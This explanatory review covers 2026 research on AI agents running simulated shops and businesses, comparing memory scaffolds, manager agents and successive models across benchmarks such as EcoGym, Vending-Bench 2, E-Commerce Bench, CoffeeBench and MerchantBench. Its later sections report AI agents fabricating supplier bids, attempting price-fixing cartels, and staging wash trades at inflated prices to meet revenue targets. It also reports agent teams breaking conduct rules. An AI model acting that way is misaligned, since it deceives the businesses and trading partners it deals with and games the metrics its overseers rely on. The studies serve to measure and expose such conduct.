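*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without extra memory, which the other two benchmarks did not do. The agents run a simulated shop loosely based on Vending-Bench. An agent can take up to four actions a day for a year, and a run typically requires at least 1,500 steps. The agent sees only the latest 128 steps, less than a tenth of the run.

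The study tested four memory modules, all of which save and retrieve information automatically rather than when the agent chooses to. The working module keeps the text of recent turns and compresses older ones before they disappear. The symbolic module extracts facts such as cash balances and current plans and puts them in a table that the agent always sees. The episodic module is a vector database of past events. It ranks memories by their similarity to the present situation, multiplied by e^(−λt), where t is the memory's age and λ sets how quickly old memories fade. The fourth is Mem0, a commercial product.

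| Memory added | Final net worth, Gemini 3 Flash | Final net worth, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5,675 | 11,274 |
| Working | 10,099 | 13,679 |
| Symbolic | 9,661 | 15,567 |
| Episodic | 8,127 | 18,939 |
| Mem0 | 7,360 | 15,406 |

Every module raised the average for both models. The working module raised Flash's average the most, by 78%, but raised Pro's the least. A different module raised Pro's average the most, by 68%, so testing the modules on one model would not have identified the best one for the other.

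The exact gains are uncertain because Hu and colleagues do not report how much the runs with memory varied. For the runs without memory, their main results give standard deviations of about 630 for Flash and 1,040 for Pro, but another table gives standard deviations of over 4,100 with almost the same averages. If the larger figures are right, five runs are too few to be confident about the smaller gains. All four modules for each model are also compared with the same baseline, so an unlucky set of runs without memory would make all four look better than they are.

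Even so, this is the best evidence that memory can improve results in a simulated business, because the gains are large and the experiment changed the memory while keeping the model and the shop the same. But Hu and colleagues also report that the memory's working module made Gemini 3 Pro perform worse in another simulation, where the agent works as a freelancer.

### The notepad that helped nobody

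*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. The study tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Each model attempted every task three times with an ordinary agent loop and three times with a scratchpad for notes added. As in the startup simulation, the program inserted the notes into the instructions on every turn.

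Each agent received a graceful degradation score, which gives partial credit. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the parts the agent completes correctly. In one programming task, finding the cause of a bug earns 0.25, a working fix earns 0.35, keeping the data intact earns 0.20 and passing the tests earns 0.20. An agent that finds and fixes the bug but damages the data and fails the tests would get 0.60.

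None of the ten models improved with the scratchpad on tasks that would take a person at least half an hour. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The other changes were smaller, and the average drop was about 0.05.

Khanal and colleagues' results support the claim that the scratchpad they tested did not help on long tasks, but not their stronger claim that memory scaffolds "universally hurt". By their own count, the scratchpad hurt six models and made no real difference to four. Even that count is questionable, because they treat a loss of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 and as harmful for two other models.

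The notes probably had little chance to improve results. Both versions of the agent received the conversation history on every turn, and Khanal and colleagues describe no step that dropped old messages, though they did cut long tool results to 4,000 characters. If the earlier messages were still there, the agent was taking notes on things it could already see. Writing a note also used up one of the 70 steps allowed per run, and repeating the notes every turn took up space, which may have brought the agent closer to its limit of 120,000 input tokens per attempt.

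Notes may help only when an agent can no longer see its full history. This could reconcile the negative result with the startup and shop simulations, where the agent loses most of its history and notes can preserve some of it. The explanation is unconfirmed because the experiments also used different models and tasks. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without notes, once with the full history and once with a short window. If the explanation is right, notes should help only with the short window.

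*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that adding memory often matters more than changing the model. It cites a benchmark on which agents completed over 80% of tasks with an active memory and about 45% with only a long context window. Those tasks depended on one another and spanned several sessions, which is where we would expect memory to help most. In EcoGym's shop, however, switching from Flash to Pro without any memory roughly doubled net worth, slightly more than adding the best memory module to Flash did.

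### Which steps can a memory tool supply?

According to He and colleagues, to stay coherent over a long period an agent has to perceive what is happening, record it, retrieve the record and act on it consistently. A failure at any step can make the others useless, which partly explains why memory tools help some agents and not others.

Memory tools help least when an agent misperceives its situation. The vending agents assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and a note would only have preserved the mistake, as Claudius's notes did with the imaginary security meeting. Software can avoid some of these errors by copying figures from the source, as a bookkeeping program copies a bank balance, but it can't interpret a late delivery for the agent.

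Recording is much easier to automate. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tested an agent that plays puzzle-like games and has an automatic log of everything it has done. Removing the tools it used to write and edit its own notes lowered its score by only 2.9 percentage points, from 41.2%. The agent could still search the log for past events. An automatic log would have included a dishonest client's failed jobs, but somebody would still have had to notice the pattern.

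Automatic records get long, so the system has to choose which parts to show the agent. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested this on customer-service tasks, with a separate agent maintaining a store of facts about the user, tool results and unfinished goals. The working agent did better when it was shown the entire store at every step than when it had no store. It scored another 2.8 points higher, averaged across three types of service, when it was shown only what mattered at that moment. The startup's scratchpad was short enough to show in full, so it didn't need this selection.

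A retrieved note can also be out of date, like Sonnet's balance of $152,000. The system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* lets a new note replace an old one, which helps if the agent writes the new one. For a bank balance, it would be safer to have the agent check the account and keep the number out of its notes.

The kind of note may also matter. He and colleagues told their agents to write reusable rules instead of one-off observations, and Opus's notes fit that description better than the daily sales summaries in Vending-Bench. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds in a card game. The agent won three games out of ten with no stored notes and six out of ten with short guides, written by people, on what to do in particular situations. It also won six out of ten with both the guides and summaries of past games. With ten games in each group, the difference between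 three wins and six could easily be luck, so this is only a hint that advice is more useful than summaries of past games.

Agents do not always act on a note, even when it is correct, current and visible. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) points out that an agent may ignore a useful memory, follow it too literally, or apply it again after the situation has changed. Sonnet could see its formula when it accepted the four jobs. Opus, the most successful agent in the simulation, once took a job from a client on its own list of clients to avoid.

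Newer models may be better at acting on their notes, but these business simulations all predate the latest models, so the evidence for more recent models comes from games. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored lower when any of four parts of its memory was removed, including the procedures it had written for itself. So stronger models can still benefit from memory, at least in games.

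Developers can also enforce a rule in software instead of relying on the agent to follow it. The startup simulation could have rejected any job from a client on the agent's list, or any job that failed Sonnet's formula, since it already had the numbers. Refund decisions are much harder to reduce to a formula, so a developer may want a second agent to check them.

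## Does a manager agent improve the work of the agents under it?

A second agent improves refund decisions only if it judges them better than the first. The results from Anthropic's shop don't show whether its AI CEO, Seymour Cash, judged them better than the agent it managed. Researchers have compared teams with and without a manager agent on programming, report writing, reading and office work. A manager improved results a lot in some of these experiments and made them worse in others.

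### What a manager can add

A manager can divide the work so that each agent concentrates on one part, as Clothius did with merchandise. It can check the work and send back what is wrong. It can also press for results by setting targets or reminding the other agents that the business has to make a profit. Developers usually add all three functions at once, so when a team with a manager does well, it is hard to tell which one helped.

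How much a manager's checking helps depends heavily on whether the manager makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker agent decides 100 customer requests and gets 20 wrong. If the manager catches 80% of the errors and the worker corrects them, four remain. If the manager catches only 10% because it makes most of the same mistakes, 18 remain.

Those two reviewers could be equally accurate overall, each judging 80 of the 100 requests correctly on its own. If a reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's, it should catch about 16 of the worker's 20 errors. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker may make mistakes on many of the same requests, and catch only two. This matters for Claudius and its CEO because they ran on the same model.

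Reviewers also object to good work. In the example, the reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the worker's would object to 16 of the 80 correct decisions. If the worker accepted every objection, the shop would again have 20 wrong decisions, four that the reviewer missed and 16 that were right until it objected. A reviewer that is no more accurate than the worker therefore helps only if one of them can find out who is right, for example by looking up a price or running a test. So we might expect managers to help when they are more capable than their workers or can verify the work.

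### Sending reports back for revision

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, Leiden University, 2026) reports the most direct test of a manager's power to reject work. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews from Amazon. In each team, a Researcher gathered the facts, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer wrote the report, a Critic checked its claims against the data, and a Manager passed the work from one agent to the next.

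For each of 43 laptops, a hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote a report. The hierarchical team's Manager could reject an agent's work and order it to try again, up to twice per report, while the flat team's Manager could comment but not reject anything. The researchers drew the model for each role at random from a pool of five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same draw for both reports on a laptop, so neither team had better models.

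The same five models then scored all 86 reports from 1 to 5. The utility score averages ratings for practical recommendations, tracing complaints to their causes, and strategic depth. The clarity score averages ratings for structure, coherence, and conciseness.

The flat teams did better on both utility and clarity. Their average utility was 4.72, against 4.62 for the hierarchical teams (effect size d = 0.42), and for clarity d was 0.34. Here d is the average difference in score between the two reports on each laptop, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer.

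Agachan and colleagues blame the revisions that the Manager requested. The hierarchical teams' final reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than the flat teams' reports, which were about the same length. The hierarchical teams' first drafts did not differ detectably from the flat teams' reports in hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. The Writer never substantially rewrote a report when the Manager asked for changes. It typically kept 88% of the draft, softened some claims and added qualifications.

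This fits the eagerness to please that Andon Labs saw in its shopkeepers. The Writer faced no penalty for ignoring the Manager, yet it made a show of complying. In a separate experiment, Zohrehvand and other colleagues found that an AI manager improved a human team's performance, so the problem may be how AI workers respond to criticism more than the criticism itself.

The evidence that revision lowered quality is less direct than the evidence that it added hedging. Agachan and colleagues report no judges' scores for the first drafts, so we can't tell whether scores fell when the hedging appeared. Within the hierarchical teams, each order to revise was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. But a Manager is more likely to send back a weak draft, which might have scored badly anyway, and leaving out three unusual runs halves the drop. In the 11 runs where the Manager never used its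 power, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though 11 pairs are too few to show a real difference.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of authority from the effect of revision. The flat teams never revised their reports, even after the Critic had read them. A flat team whose Writer could choose whether to act on the Critic's comments might have hedged just as much. The hierarchical team's Manager also read everything the team had produced, while the flat team's Manager read only the latest piece of work.

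The importance of the lower scores is debatable. A customer would struggle to notice a difference of about 0.09 points near the top of a five-point scale. The judges were the same models that wrote the reports, and they often disagreed about individual scores, although all five favoured the flat teams on utility. Two people compared the reports on 20 laptops without knowing which team had written them, and chose the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference. One mostly preferred the flat reports and the other the hierarchical ones.

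Hedging is sometimes justified. Some reports drew on as few as five customer reviews, and with so few, "the hinge may be weak" is a more honest conclusion than "the hinge is weak". The researchers checked whether the reports gave the right specifications, but not whether their analysis was correct.

The paper concludes that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and lowers quality when the manager can only give opinions. Its data support only the second claim. In 85 of the 86 reports, the agents had copied every specification correctly, so the Manager had almost no verifiable errors to find.

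### A strong manager with a weak worker

Programming is a better test of verification because a test suite can show whether a repair works. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) used 200 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass the project's tests. The manager was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the worker was GPT-5 mini, a much cheaper and weaker model.

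The manager could not open the code. It read the description of the problem and sent the worker up to three questions, such as how a function handles missing values. After reading the answers, it could ask more questions or write a plan. The worker then changed the code, and the manager approved the result or sent it back with corrections, for up to three rounds.

This pair solved 124 problems (62%). Sonnet alone solved 120 (60%), and GPT-5 mini alone solved 101 (51%). The pair did about as well as Sonnet alone, but the manager raised the weaker model's success rate by 11 percentage points. Liu estimates that the pair used about a fifth as many Sonnet tokens as Sonnet working alone, but more than twice as many tokens in total.

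Most of the improvement came from the manager's questions and plans. In a simpler arrangement, the worker worked without direction and Sonnet only reviewed the result. That solved 53%, two percentage points more than the worker alone. Sonnet was a much better programmer than the worker, but as a reviewer it saw only the changes and a summary of what the worker had done, and it could not run anything.

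Liu also tried GPT-5 mini as the manager of another GPT-5 mini, on 50 of the problems. The pair solved 21 (42%), while GPT-5 mini alone solved 22 (44%). A difference of one problem is too small to support Liu's conclusion that a manager without superior ability makes things worse, and Liu warns elsewhere in the paper that identical set-ups can differ by ten percentage points on small samples. The result does suggest that the weak manager didn't help, even though the pair used about five times as many tokens as the single agent.

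With Sonnet as manager, the team solved 32 of those same 50 problems, compared with 21 under the weak manager. This is the study's best evidence that the manager's ability matters, because the worker and the procedure stayed the same.

The overall results may exaggerate the benefit, because Liu compared three ways of instructing the worker on apparently the same 50 problems and kept the most successful. On those 50, the worker solved ten more problems with Sonnet managing it, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 150, it solved 13 more, a gain of about nine points.

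Liu kept the manager away from the code after finding, in early trials on five problems, that a manager with access tended to read a file, announce that someone had already fixed the bug and delegate nothing. The restriction made checking harder, because the manager knew only what the worker told it. In one case, the team succeeded only because the worker noticed a missing setting that the plan didn't mention.

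### A company of agents taking a reading test

A team can succeed with a manager that is no more capable than the agents under it. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) arranged copies of one model like a company. A chief executive, a technology chief and an operations chief plan the work and choose which skills it needs. A drafter writes a first answer, and a reviewer and a specialist help when the plan calls for them. Another agent writes the final answer, and a compliance officer checks its format.

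Wang and colleagues compared this company with a single agent and with a flat team, in which nearly all the same agents discuss the question as equals. They used three tests, each scored out of 100. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, MuSR has long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 has short passages with questions that the passages may not answer.

| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat team | Company |
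|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

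The company beat the single agent every time and the flat team in seven cases out of nine. It used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team, because the agents did not all have to join one long discussion. It used at least four times as many tokens as the single agent.

Some of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from leaving questions unanswered. The single agents answered every question, even when the passage didn't contain the answer, and the flat teams nearly always did too. The company declined between 19% and 37% of the unanswerable questions. This is useful in a business, where an agent should sometimes tell a customer that it doesn't know the delivery date. But a developer might get the same effect by telling a single agent more clearly that it may decline.

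Declining to answer cannot explain the whole gain. With GPT-5 mini, the company's score rose by 35 points. The company declined about 20 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the flat team did, which could have added at most about 20 points even if every question had been unanswerable.

The rest may be partly due to how the answers were worded. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are scored with F1, which compares the words in an answer with those in the correct one. If the correct answer is "Leiden" and an agent writes "It is in Leiden", only one of its four words matches, so it scores 40 instead of 100 even though it was right. The company had an agent whose job was to put the final answer in the form the test required. The flat team had that agent too, but only as one participant in a group discussion. On SQuAD 2.0, the company did nearly as well under its strictest limits on discussion,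 which suggests that long deliberation among the managers was not the main reason for its success.

Wang and colleagues changed the planning, reviewing, final editing and number of rounds at once, so we can't tell from their results which of these a business would need. The results do show that a hierarchy can help without a stronger model at the top.

### Which work gets better with a manager?

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six kinds of task, running each model as a single agent and in four types of team. The expanded 2026 version covers 260 combinations. In a centralized team, a manager hands out work and combines the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals. In an independent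 team, the agents work without talking to each other. A hybrid team has both a manager and some direct discussion between agents.

The researchers kept the tools and instructions the same and matched total computation, because a team might otherwise have done better just by doing more work. The table shows average success rates for single agents and for centralized teams.

| Task | Single agent | With a manager | Relative change |
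|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The simple average over the six tasks is 45.5% for single agents and 44.0% for teams with a manager. This average doesn't show the very large difference between financial analysis and Minecraft.

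Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's regulatory filings while another looks for news and a third studies its operations, and the manager combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget had to follow one line of enquiry after another, which limited how much it could explore. Every type of team did much better than the single agent on this task. Even independent agents with no manager did 57% better. Much of the benefit therefore came from dividing the research, though having a manager increased it.

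In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six stones in the right squares and crafted the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which was quick, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The agents used their limited computation budget on messages to each other, and every type of team did worse than an agent working alone. A business that could afford more computation might lose less performance, but it would still have to pay for the messages.

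Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Capable agents make fewer mistakes for others to correct, but coordination still adds overhead. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) similarly finds that delegation and parallel agents matter less for current frontier models doing machine-learning engineering.

The evidence for the 45% threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because one result passes their strictest statistical check. But that result shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The result that measures whether extra agents help less as single agents improve does not pass the check. A single-agent score below 45% also doesn't mean that a manager will help. Single agents scored only 34% on the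 text-command tasks, and adding a manager lowered performance.

Their statistical model is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting how well one will do. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases the researchers held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

A manager limited how far errors spread as agents passed work along. Kim and colleagues estimated this spread, setting a single agent at 1. Independent agents scored 17.2 and teams with a manager scored 4.4, because the manager caught some mistakes before they reached the final answer. These figures measure the extra work caused by errors, not how often the results were wrong. Teams failed tasks at most about 1.3 times as often as single agents. A manager may therefore be worth having if the business already needs several agents, but this benefit is not a reason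 to use several agents in the first place.

### Does the manager have to be better than the workers?

Liu's programming experiment suggests that a manager's ability matters a lot, and two other studies support this. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the size of the manager and the workers on GAIA, a test of general research questions. When a manager with 8 billion parameters reasoned before acting, the team scored about 23 whether its workers had 1.7 billion, 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings of managers and specialists on operating buildings. Accuracy depended mainly on the manager, and better specialists helped little under a weak manager.

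Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research. For all three developers' models, a weak manager with strong workers did better than a strong manager with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a weak manager with strong workers also beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. This is only one kind of task, but it shows that the best model shouldn't always be the manager.

A possible explanation is that the stronger model should do the hardest part of the job. In Liu's experiment, the manager had to work out what was wrong with the code, and the worker mostly carried out the plan. In web research, the workers have to find obscure information, and a manager can do little with poor findings. The studies differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

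A strong model may also be a poor delegator. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) found that managers built on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to solve the task themselves before passing it to a single worker, even when that worker was better at it.

The evidence on verification is also mixed. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, agents that could check each other's work made 23% fewer factual errors on average, and 31% fewer in financial analysis, where the answers contained figures that an agent could check. A manager did not improve programming, even though programming offers the best checks. A single programming agent can run the tests itself, so a manager learns nothing new by running them again.

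Verification therefore seems to help only when the worker can't or doesn't check its own work. The second possibility fits Claudius's early price quotes. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about data and found that a manager helped most where an agent working alone didn't investigate. Models that tended to answer too early gained 27.5 percentage points, and more than half of that gain came from questions they had previously answered without using any tool.

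A rule to check before answering can replace part of what a manager does, as the quoting procedure did in Anthropic's shop. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the whole team, produced only 7% to 37% of the manager's benefit.

The original hypothesis needs changing. A more capable manager helped in several experiments, but *OrgAgent* improved results without one, and a manager's ability to verify work did not help when the worker could already do so. A manager seems to help when it supplies something the worker lacks, such as a better plan, a check the worker would skip, or another agent to take over part of the job. A CEO agent that runs on the same model as the shopkeeper and gets its information about each refund from the shopkeeper supplies very little.

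### How similar are these tasks to running a business?

The reading tests in *OrgAgent* are the least like running a business, because the agents have all the information in front of them and a wrong answer to one question does not make the next one harder. Liu's programming problems are more realistic, but each has a definite end and, unlike a shop's decision about whether a loyal customer deserves a refund, a test suite that settles whether the work is good.

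The Leiden reports are the kind of document a business produces, and their quality is similarly hard to verify. But no one acted on them, so their advice was never tested. If a shop had stocked a laptop because of a report, the laptop's sales would have shown whether the confident or the hedged version gave better advice.

In Kim and colleagues' study, a manager made almost no difference on the office tasks, which are closer to daily administration. Their financial analysis tasks resemble comparing suppliers or researching a new market, which several agents can do at the same time. Handling cash and stock is more like the Minecraft tasks, because each purchase changes what the business can afford next. These comparisons suggest dividing the research among several agents and leaving one in charge of the money, although none of these researchers tested that arrangement in a shop. The distinction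 would also be relevant to Andon Labs' shops, where lead agents oversee both kinds of work.

The experiment that most closely matches business decisions was led by researchers at Anthropic. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, in which the agents acted as a business consultancy or a software development team. The teams were better at achieving the business goals, but they broke the rules of conduct for their models more often. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole, and those that behaved well failed to correct the others. If dividing the work makes agents both more competent and less careful, a business that judges a team only by its profits will overlook the misconduct.

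None of these experiments isolates the effect of a manager pressing for results. The Leiden Manager could demand changes but had no sales target, and Liu's manager had no budget to protect. So we don't know whether a manager that keeps repeating the profit goal makes a shopkeeper more careful, or whether a reminder in the shopkeeper's own instructions would work as well.

The experiments are also much shorter than the life of a business. The Leiden teams finished a report in about four minutes on average, and Liu's manager reviewed at most three versions of a repair. An experiment that ends after a few exchanges would not show a manager gradually becoming more lenient, as Seymour Cash did.

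## How much of the improvement comes from better models rather than scaffolding?

While Anthropic was adding software, a quoting procedure and two more agents to its shop, it also upgraded the model behind Claudius twice, so the shop's results can't show which change raised its earnings. The difference matters to an owner, who can write a procedure in an afternoon but has to wait for a developer to release a better model. Researchers have since run simulated businesses in which every model gets the same scaffolding, and a few have run the same model under different scaffolding. The choice of model usually made the larger difference, but how much an agent gained from scaffolding depended heavily on its model.

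### Four versions of one shop

To separate the two effects, someone would have to run four versions of the same shop, combining an old and a new model with old and new scaffolding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four shops made these monthly profits:

| | Old scaffolding | New scaffolding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | −$200 | $100 |
| New model | $200 | $900 |

The new model raises profit by $400 with the old scaffolding, and the new scaffolding raises it by $300 with the old model. If the two improvements added up, the shop with both would make $500. It makes $900, and statisticians call the extra $400 an interaction. It could arise if the new scaffolding displays what each item cost and only the new model uses those figures.

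Because the interaction between the model and the scaffolding is so large, the model's share of the $1,100 total improvement depends on which is upgraded first. The better model adds $400 (36% of the total) if it comes before the scaffolding and $800 (73%) if it comes after.

An interaction can also be negative. If the shop with both improvements made only $300, the new scaffolding would add $300 to the old model's profit but only $100 to the new model's, perhaps because the new model already checks costs without a rule telling it to. Newer models therefore make better use of scaffolding when the interaction is positive and need it less when the interaction is negative.

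Anthropic ran only the first and last of these four shops. *EcoGym* ran all four combinations in its memory experiment, testing a weaker and a stronger model with and without memory. Which model benefited more depended on the kind of memory. The vector database of past events added more to the stronger model's net worth, while the module that compresses recent history added more to the weaker one's. So "scaffolding" is too broad a category to have a single effect, even in one simulated shop.

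### Vending-Bench 2

If every model gets the same scaffolding, differences in profit come from the models, apart from luck and how well each model suits the set-up. Andon Labs' second vending simulation has the longest record of such scores. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that the agent starts with $500.

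Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, finished with $5,478. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out a month later and made $3,591. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and made $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The best of these scores rose by 46% in about three months, although newer models did not always score higher.

In May, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as "much worse" on the benchmark than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5 also underperformed, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence.

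In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) explains that the agent was competing with other vending machines, two of them run by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competition would normally reduce profits, while the price fixing that the agents attempted could increase them, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier scores.

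A higher balance also doesn't always mean better management. Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers while setting its record. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models and showed none of the deception Andon Labs had found in them. Its better behavior may explain some of its lost profit. But according to a post collected by Backlist, the model's system card (the safety documentation that Anthropic publishes with a new model) contains another explanation, that the model was not robust against adversarial agents.

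Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, based on a calculation rather than a person playing. Opus 4.6 made about an eighth of that amount.

### Online shops in China

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) has the widest comparison of successive models. Most of the researchers are from the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models. In the benchmark, an agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It haggles with suppliers, buys stock, sets prices, ships orders and deals with returns. Roughly a quarter of the suppliers are frauds. Fixed rules decide what suppliers will accept and how customers respond to prices. A language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so an agent can't talk a supplier into a deal the rules don't allow.

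All 18 models had the same 18 tools, the same context limit and a store for up to 20 notes. Each ran the business five times. These are the results for three developers' models, from oldest to newest:

| Model | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 616 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 2 of 5 |
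| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 231 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 11 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47 | 28 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 111 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average of all 18 models, and Claude Fable 5 came second with 805,000 yuan. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table made about twice as much as their companies' oldest, with the same scaffolding. The Qwen models improved much more, but partly because the last two belong to the more powerful Max line.

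Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made almost the same amount on average, but Opus 4.7 was an improvement because it never went bankrupt, while Opus 4.6 did twice.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.7, the reverse of their order on Vending-Bench 2. Opus 4.8 was weak against adversarial agents in both simulations. In this one, it spent 5.4% of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers, compared with 0.1% for Opus 4.7, and bargained worse. But fraud cost fairly little in this market, because some fraudulent suppliers charged prices within the normal range and others delivered most of the goods. Opus 4.8 could absorb the losses if it ran the rest of the business better. The same upgrade could therefore help or hurt a shop, depending on who it deals with.

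### A coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents other firms to deal with. The Japanese AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA first released the benchmark in June 2026, and its updated results cover much newer models. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers each start with $7,000 and trade with one another for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five firms. Beans go stale, invoices fall due, and a festival temporarily quadruples demand.

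Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average over three runs and GPT-6 Astra $14,369. The standard deviations were $3,541 and $773, so the order of those two could easily be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 was a distant third with $5,577. Three of the eight models earned less than the $3,163 made by a simple program that followed fixed rules.

These models are all recent, so the results reflect differences between developers and product lines more than progress over time. Price is also a poor guide to performance. Sonnet cost $42 per run in fees and Opus cost $156.

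Much of Sonnet's lead came from hard bargaining. It typically offered farmers 15% less than they asked and paid about $4 a kilogram for raw beans, while other models paid $5 to $7. The two farmers together earned $3,100 in its runs, compared with $5,000 to $13,000 in the other models' runs. The farmers had little choice because there were only two roasters to sell to, so Sonnet might lose much of this advantage in a larger market.

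Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct in these runs, but in another test they told the roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or lose their jobs. Two roasters running on Astra then sold each other coffee at absurd prices in all three runs. In one, they swapped 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each could book $30,000 of revenue. Sonnet refused such offers every time. A business that rewarded its agents on revenue alone would have counted Astra's trades as a large improvement.

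### Eight models, two kinds of scaffolding

None of the three benchmarks discussed so far was built to compare scaffolding as well as models. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the four-shop experiment. Its agents run an online store for a simulated year, choosing from 98,843 real products on a Chinese wholesale site. The store buys each item from the supplier only after a customer orders it. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list 50 products at once.

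Each of eight models ran the store three times with ReAct, a minimal scaffold that is little more than the basic agent loop, and three times with Hermes, a free general-purpose agent program from Nous Research. Hermes adds tools for running code, planning and keeping notes, and it periodically writes procedures based on the agent's experience. The table shows average final net assets in thousands of yuan.

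| Model | ReAct | Hermes | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | +12% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 | +64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | −4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 | +42% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | +188% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 | +71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 | +155% |

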